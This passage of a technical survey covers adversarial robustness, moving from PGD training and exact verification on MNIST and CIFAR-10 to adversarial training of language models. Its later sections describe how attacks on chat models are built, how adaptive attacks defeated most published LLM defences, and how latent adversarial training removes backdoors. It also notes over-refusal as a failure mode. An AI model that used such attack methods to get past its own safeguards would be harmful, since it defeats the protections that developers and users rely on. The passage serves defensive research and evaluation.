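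The MIT method's CIFAR-10 network had 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.75% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so the claim that attacks without gradients are weaker holds there. On MNIST, the claim fails when Square Attack is compared with the usual form of PGD, although Gowal and colleagues' tuned version finds errors on four more images than Square Attack's challenge entry. A tester can't know in advance which case applies to a new network.

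### Comparing PGD with exact answers

All these comparisons are between attacks, so they give only a lower bound on how much PGD misses. Measuring the total requires a method that can prove that no adversarial example exists.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied Reluplex, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, to two small MNIST networks, one trained normally and one with PGD training. For ten test images and each of the nine wrong labels, the researchers found an adversarial example with Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used Reluplex to search for closer ones until it proved that none existed. They repeated this for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, and some searches ran out of time. Each completed search gave the exact distance to the nearest input with that label, so no future attack can find a closer one. The smallest adversarial changes were about four times as large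 for the network with PGD training. Gradient masking can't produce this result, so it is important evidence for PGD training. But ten images on one small network are too few to estimate reliably how often an attack misses a closer adversarial example, and the study tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, not PGD.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake formulated the search for adversarial examples as a mixed-integer program. This exact verification found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack on every network they tried.

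For one larger network, published results narrow the miss rate to a small range. The certified MNIST network from the previous section has a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%. The network's clean accuracy is 98.38%, so between 4.42% and 5.06% of the test images are vulnerable. A single 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 95.32% accuracy, so it found errors on 3.06% of the images and missed between 31% and 40% of the vulnerable ones. Nine runs of Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss still missed between 21% and 31%.

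This network was trained for certification, not with PGD, so the rates may not carry over to the MIT networks. But they are in line with the minimum of 43% for a single run on the MNIST challenge network, and in both cases the misses are only a few per cent of all test images. Exact methods can't yet check large CIFAR-10 networks in a similar way.

### Surviving PGD as evidence of robustness

The belief that any network that survives PGD is robust has held up by far the worst. It was already doubtful in 2017, because defensive distillation had shown that a network can defeat gradient attacks while still having adversarial examples. The MIT group's evidence doesn't support it either, because they studied the loss around images only for ordinary and PGD-trained networks, not for networks with a built-in defence that might disturb the gradients.

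Croce and Hein's results show how badly PGD can mislead in such cases. Four of the defences they tested are variations on adversarial training: adversarial interpolation training, bilateral adversarial training, feature scattering and sensible adversarial learning. The table compares them with the MIT method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Published accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
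|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| PGD training (MIT) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

All four networks look at least 11 points more robust than the MIT network under cross-entropy, but they are at least seven points less robust under AutoAttack. Most of the reversal comes from the DLR column. The DLR attack is also first-order, since it follows gradients of a function of the logits, yet it finds errors on 20 to 40 percentage points more of the test images than the cross-entropy attack does. The conjecture therefore fails for these networks even when the attacker uses only gradients.

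The weaker test would have misled a defender about more than these four networks. Croce and Hein tested 20 other CIFAR-10 networks at the same ε. Five of them looked more robust than the MIT network under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but were less robust under AutoAttack, where one of the five had zero robust accuracy.

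## What the perturbation set leaves out, in images and in text

Even a network with zero robust loss would be safe only from the changes in S, which somebody has to choose. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look alike to people, and they called better measures of similarity an important direction for future research. The ℓ∞ ball is a rough substitute. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it includes changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, a total of about 235, but it excludes changing a single pixel from black to white, which hardly anyone would notice.

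The perturbation set S can leave out changes that people would ignore, or include changes that alter what the image shows, and the ball used for MNIST does both.

Protection inside one set can even reduce protection outside it. In the earlier linear example, the input (0.6, 0.2) has a margin of 1.0 under both the weights (5/3, 0) and the weights (1.25, 1.25). With no limits on pixel values, an ℓ∞ attacker has to move each pixel by 0.6 to fool the first classifier but only by 0.4 to fool the second. An ℓ1 attacker, who has a limit on the sum of all changes, does best by changing only a pixel with the largest weight. This takes a change of 0.6 to fool the first classifier and 0.8 to fool the second. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours the first classifier, which is weaker against ℓ1 attacks.

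### Sparse and Euclidean attacks on the MNIST network

Four months after the MIT paper, Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Their attack, EAD, keeps a weighted sum of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation small while pushing a wrong logit above the correct one by a chosen margin. They attacked three undefended networks of the same design at once, without using the MIT network's gradients, and then ran the resulting images on the MIT network.

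With a margin of 50, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 test images. That figure exaggerates the problem because the successful changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 5.8, and the MIT paper notes that changes with a norm of up to 4 can make people misread digits too. With a margin of 10, the attack succeeded 39.9% of the time, and the average norm was 2.6. This is better evidence of a weakness, though Sharma and Chen judged by eye that the distortion was small and did not report asking other people to label the images.

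Mądry and colleagues claimed some protection outside the ball. Using PGD, they reported that their MNIST network "retains significant resistance" to ℓ2 attacks and has quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the published weights with a wider range of attacks. An ℓ2 version of PGD needed a median change of 4.8 to cause an error, close to the original result, but the Boundary Attack needed only 1.4. This attack, which uses only the network's final label, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

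An undefended network had a median of 1.1, so PGD training added very little ℓ2 robustness. Most of the apparent resistance came from gradient masking, and the thresholding filters described in the previous section are a likely cause.

Schott and colleagues also counted how many pixels an attacker has to change. Their Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network makes an error, then restores the original pixels one by one wherever the error persists. The MIT network failed after a median of 4 changed pixels, compared with 9 for the undefended network. These are the accuracies that remained after all their attacks:

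| Network | ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | ℓ2 limit of 1.5 | 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| PGD training (MIT) | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Pixels rounded to black or white | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Schott and colleagues conclude that PGD training does little more for MNIST than rounding the pixels, because the median ℓ∞ distance to an error is 0.34 for both the PGD-trained network and the network with rounded pixels. At ε = 0.3, however, the PGD-trained network is 24 percentage points more accurate, so the conclusion depends on whether one compares median distances or accuracy at that ε.

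Schott and colleagues proposed ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", which trains a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. Neither version of ABS does well against all three kinds of change. Schott and colleagues concede that the design prevents the attacker from computing gradients, which may have made ABS look better than it is. In a first test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

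The PGD-trained network is also fragile just outside the ball it was trained on. In the MIT group's tests, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. The filters may explain this too. A threshold slightly above 0.3 blocks every allowed change to a black pixel, but with a slightly larger budget, changes across the whole background can get through. Training doesn't reward a safety margin. Schott and colleagues point out that at a limit of 0.35, the rounding version of ABS would have far outperformed the PGD-trained network.

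### Rotations and shifts

A digit turned by 20° is still the same digit, but the turn changes many pixels from black to white, so it lies far outside the ℓ∞ ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, whose team included three of the MIT paper's five authors, tested rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as robust only if the network classified all of them correctly. Their ℓ∞-trained networks were similar to those in the MIT paper:

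| Network | Unchanged images | One random rotation and shift | Worst on the grid | Worst shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% | 89.80% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ PGD training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% | 34.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ PGD training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% | 59.02% |

On MNIST, PGD training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts. It barely changed accuracy under rotations alone, which was about 71% for the ordinary network and 72% for the PGD-trained one. Neither CIFAR-10 network had much protection against rotations or shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues combined ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

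Gradient attacks also work badly on this set. A rotation and shift has only three parameters, one angle and two distances, and the loss is differentiable with respect to all three, so PGD can search over them. Against the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, 200 steps of PGD left 81.23% accuracy, while ten random rotations and shifts left 51.18% and the grid left 1.20%. The loss has many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions where the search gets stuck. The MIT group's finding that all the maxima have similar losses depends on the set. The group tested pixel changes in an ℓ∞ ball, so a user who picks another S has to check the inner problem again.

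The min-max formula still works if the trainer solves the inner problem differently. Engstrom and colleagues picked ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training, but compared with training on a single random transformation, it raised worst-case accuracy from 58.90% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.90% to 52.76% on ImageNet. Taking a majority vote over the model's predictions on several random transformations of the input raised accuracy further, to as much as 82% on CIFAR-10.

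### Training on several sets at once

An obvious remedy is to train against several kinds of change together. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two objectives for perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ:

$$\rho_{\max}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad \rho_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

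The max objective is the original robust loss with the union of all the perturbation sets as S. The trainer runs one attack per set and trains only on the example with the highest loss. For the average objective, it trains on the examples from all the attacks.

The average and max objectives can rank two networks differently. Suppose an attacker with two perturbation sets can raise network A's loss on an image to 0.1 with the first set and 0.9 with the second, and network B's loss to 0.6 with either. A has the lower average loss (0.5 against 0.6), but B has the lower maximum (0.6 against 0.9). Only B is certain to classify the image correctly under both sets, because a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct classification.

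Sometimes no network can resist both sets. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the artificial data used earlier to explain the loss of clean accuracy. Those data have one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 900 weak features with means of ±0.1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift all the weak features of a positive example so that they look negative. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature of a negative example. The two attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, in which the strong feature is usually positive and the weak ones look negative. Any label the classifier gives such an input is wrong for one of the two attacks. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

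The two perturbation sets don't overlap much in this example, although each budget is small in its own norm. Shifting the 900 weak features by 0.2 each requires an ℓ1 budget of 180, and flipping the strong feature requires an ℓ∞ budget of 2.

The results are less extreme on real data. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on several perturbation sets usually raised error by 5 to 10 points compared with a network trained and tested on one of them. The exception was MNIST with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, where accuracy was only about 50%. The network had learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks in a way that masked the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks relied on. Those attacks failed, so the network looked robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes until gradient-free attacks found the errors. Training with a strong first-order attack therefore doesn't rule out gradient masking.

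Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that separate attacks are part of the problem, because each one sees only its own ball. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) combines the balls within a single search. At each step, it computes one candidate for each norm p:

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big)$$

Here vₚ is the steepest step under norm p, and Πₛₚ projects the result back into that norm's ball. The search keeps the candidate with the highest loss and takes its next step from there. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are the same as in ordinary PGD. A pure ℓ1 step would change only the pixel with the largest gradient entry, which is slow, so both research groups change several of the highest-ranking pixels at once.

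They compared the methods on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with limits of 0.3, 2.0 and 10 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ1 | MNIST, all three | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
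| Max | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD does best against the combined attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against them is three times that of ℓ∞ training, while its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is less than 3 points lower. On MNIST, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is nearly 28 points lower than that of ℓ∞ training.

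The average objective beats the max objective on CIFAR-10, although only the max objective targets the combined attacks. This would be surprising if every attack found its true maximum, so it suggests that weak inner attacks, rather than a conflict between the sets, cause much of the lost accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ1 PGD is an even clearer case, with 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. On MNIST, nearly all the networks from the three combined methods had more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks, and most of the further drop came from one gradient-free attack. MSD was also easier to tune, with about 40% of its MNIST runs exceeding 50% accuracy, while only a tenth of the max objective's runs exceeded 40%.

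A union of three balls still covers only known kinds of attack. It doesn't include rotations, for example, and an attacker may also mix kinds. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who use part of their budget on one kind of change and the rest on another. For a linear classifier, mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes gives the attacker no advantage, because the drop in margin is a weighted average of what each attack achieves alone. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts can be strictly stronger than either alone, even for a linear classifier, and Tramèr and Boneh observed the same in trained networks.

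### Sets that change the true class

Enlarging S is useful only up to a point. In the extreme case that Mądry and colleagues describe, the budget exceeds 0.5 per pixel and an attacker can turn every image uniform grey. No classifier's robust accuracy can then be higher than the share of the most common class.

When Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network with larger perturbation budgets, its accuracy under PGD was 91.14% at ε = 0.3 and 11.35% at ε = 0.4. At 0.4, its accuracy on clean images was also 11.35%, which is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network had apparently learned to classify every image as a 1. No network can do better than that under attack when ε is 0.5 or more. At 0.4, however, the low accuracy was a failure of training, because a later network has a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget.

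That certificate turned out to protect the wrong answers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes within the ball that alter what people see but leave the network's label the same. They call the results invariance adversarial examples. To produce them automatically, they took a test image, looked for the most similar image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also made some by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the new image agreed on a different digit. The success rates, for 100 test images, were:

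| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the images with a budget of 0.4, the certified network's answers matched people's labels 60% of the time for the automatic changes and 12% of the time for those made by hand. These figures are close to the shares of images whose label had not changed, because the network kept its original answer, as the certificate guaranteed, even when people no longer agreed with it.

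Even the usual budget of 0.3 is too large for some digits. An attacker can draw a faint new stroke at a brightness of 0.3 and fade an old one to 0.7, although no allowed change can make a black pixel brighter than a white one. The network from an earlier section has 93.32% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3, so for that share of test images it provably gives the original label everywhere in the ball. If people would read a different digit somewhere in the ball for 26% of test images, then at least 19% of test images fall in both groups, and for each of these the network is guaranteed to give some image in the ball a label that people would reject. The 26% comes from a sample of 100, so it is uncertain by several points, and the true share could be higher because the attackers may have missed some changes.

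No single value of ε suits every image. Suppose that the nearest image of another class is 0.25 away from one digit and 0.6 away from another. With ε = 0.4, training forces the network to give a wrong label near the first digit, but doesn't protect against a harmless change of 0.5 to the second. Changing the norm doesn't solve this. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise.

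They also prove that a perfect measure of similarity is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place an image closer to others of its own class than to any image of another class, so one could classify new images without error by finding the nearest labelled example. S therefore can't completely define the changes people would ignore unless the classification problem is already solved.

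In their tests, more robust networks gave labels that differed from people's more often on these images, and even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. They used MNIST because no other dataset at the time had networks robust enough to show the effect, and they predicted that it would appear on other datasets as networks became more robust. In the later study of attacked CIFAR-10 images, people rejected the original label of 727 images, which fits that prediction.

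### Why text has no obvious ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it has no equivalent small step for a token, which can only be replaced by a different token. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

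It is also unclear what S should be for text. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Raina and colleagues note that it is hard to measure whether people would notice a change to text, so researchers limit the change with a substitute measure of distance.

A token can't be changed by a small amount, so adversarial training on text usually perturbs the embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model's first layer assigns to a token, and these numbers can change gradually. If e is the list of embeddings for a text, the trainer uses ordinary PGD steps to find a small δ that raises the loss at e + δ, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point.

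The perturbed embedding e + δ usually doesn't correspond to any text. Suppose the nearest other word is at distance 1 from the original word's embedding, and ε is 0.1. The ball then contains only the original word, so even a perfect guarantee for the ball covers no altered text. If the trainer raises ε until the ball includes other words, some of them may have a different meaning, which is the invariance problem again. Any robustness to real changes in text has to come from the network generalising beyond S.

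Raina and colleagues tested how well this works for classifiers of film reviews. PGD-K and FreeLB perturb the embeddings, while ASCC keeps them within the region spanned by a word's synonyms. The last method in the table trains on texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters. The other two attacks replace words:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Textfooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
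| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| PGD-K | 88.24% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 26.05% |
| FreeLB | 88.74% | 19.51% | 24.55% | 24.52% |
| ASCC | 87.77% | 15.13% | 23.50% | 26.80% |
| DeepWordBug texts | 87.12% | 22.36% | 26.11% | 37.43% |

The methods that perturb embeddings gained between 2 and 6 points, much less than PGD training gains on images. ASCC has a more sensible perturbation set than a plain ball, but it did no better overall, and it did slightly worse against Textfooler than ordinary training did. Training on real altered texts helped most against the attack that produced them.

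### Min-max training of large language models

Chat models add another difficulty because they produce text instead of choosing a label. Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests however the user words them. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against altered texts and published the work with their *HarmBench* test suite in 2024. This training took a great deal of computation because it searched over real tokens.

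Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) moved the search to the embeddings in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The attacker starts with a harmful request and shifts its embeddings, within a fixed bound, to make a harmful answer more likely. The defender trains the model to refuse at the shifted embeddings and to make the harmful answer less likely. In outline, the objective is

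$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta,e+\delta^*)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[L_{\text{help}}(\theta,e)\big]$$

where δ\* is the attacker's choice and λ sets the weight of the second loss, which rewards useful answers to ordinary requests. Without this second loss, a model could do very well by refusing everything. The smallest MNIST networks in the MIT paper found the same kind of solution when they predicted one class for every image.

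Because the attacker can follow gradients, the method needs orders of magnitude less computation than a search over tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The models became substantially more robust to three attacks that alter real text, none of which was used in training. This is a much better result than one would expect from the film-review classifiers. Over-refusal remained a risk, and Xhonneux and colleagues warn that common tests of a model's knowledge can miss it because those tests don't present questions as a chat.

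Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of hidden layers. In 2015, Huang's group had already suggested attacking an intermediate layer. If h is a layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the inner problem is to find a δ of limited size that raises the loss of g(h + δ). Researchers hope that later layers represent meaning more directly than tokens do, so one small region of activations may correspond to many different wordings.

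Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to protect models from failures that the trainer has no examples of. Their untargeted attacker raises the loss on the desired output. They tested image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators against kinds of attack left out of training and against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the input. Latent training usually gave better robustness and clean performance than adversarial training on the inputs.

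In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) had the attacker search for activations that make one particular unwanted answer likely. The defender trains the model to give the desired answer, and also trains it on ordinary text to preserve its abilities. They report better robustness than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation. The method also removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, and made it harder for a model to relearn knowledge that earlier training had removed.

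The bound is even less meaningful for activations than for embeddings. People can judge whether ε is too large by looking at an altered image, but not by looking at a hidden vector. The trainer has to choose the layer and the bound by trial and error, and nobody knows which real texts produce activations inside the allowed region. These methods therefore use the min-max procedure without the guarantee that motivated it.

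Two papers try to bring the training closer to real text. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) trains on altered texts with continuous perturbations added on top. It counts a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds, the same rule that careful testers use for images. By this measure, attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences, and training took about as long as with purely continuous methods. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how much text the training attack needs to add. In a simplified model, they prove that training against additions of length of order √M is enough to resist additions of order M, and their experiments on language models support this result. If it holds more widely, training on real tokens would take much less computation.

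### Harder to define and harder to test

Such results should be read with caution. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks adapted to each one. They defeated most of them, although many of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The defences relied on several different ideas, so the outcome can't be used to judge adversarial training in particular. It does show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness in text, as it was for image classifiers.

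Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness is a harder problem for language models than it was for image classifiers. For images, S is a short formula and an error is a wrong label, so researchers can agree on whether an attack succeeded. An attacker may write almost anything to a chat model, and researchers can disagree about whether its answer is harmful. Automatic attacks on text are also weaker optimisers than PGD is on pixels, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that the model is robust. Rando and colleagues point to the slow progress on the much simpler image problem and warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

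The argument is strongest for open-ended chat. But a review classifier with a fixed list of synonyms for each word has a finite perturbation set S and a clear definition of an error, so researchers can test it much as they test an image classifier. Its robustness then covers only the substitutions on that list.
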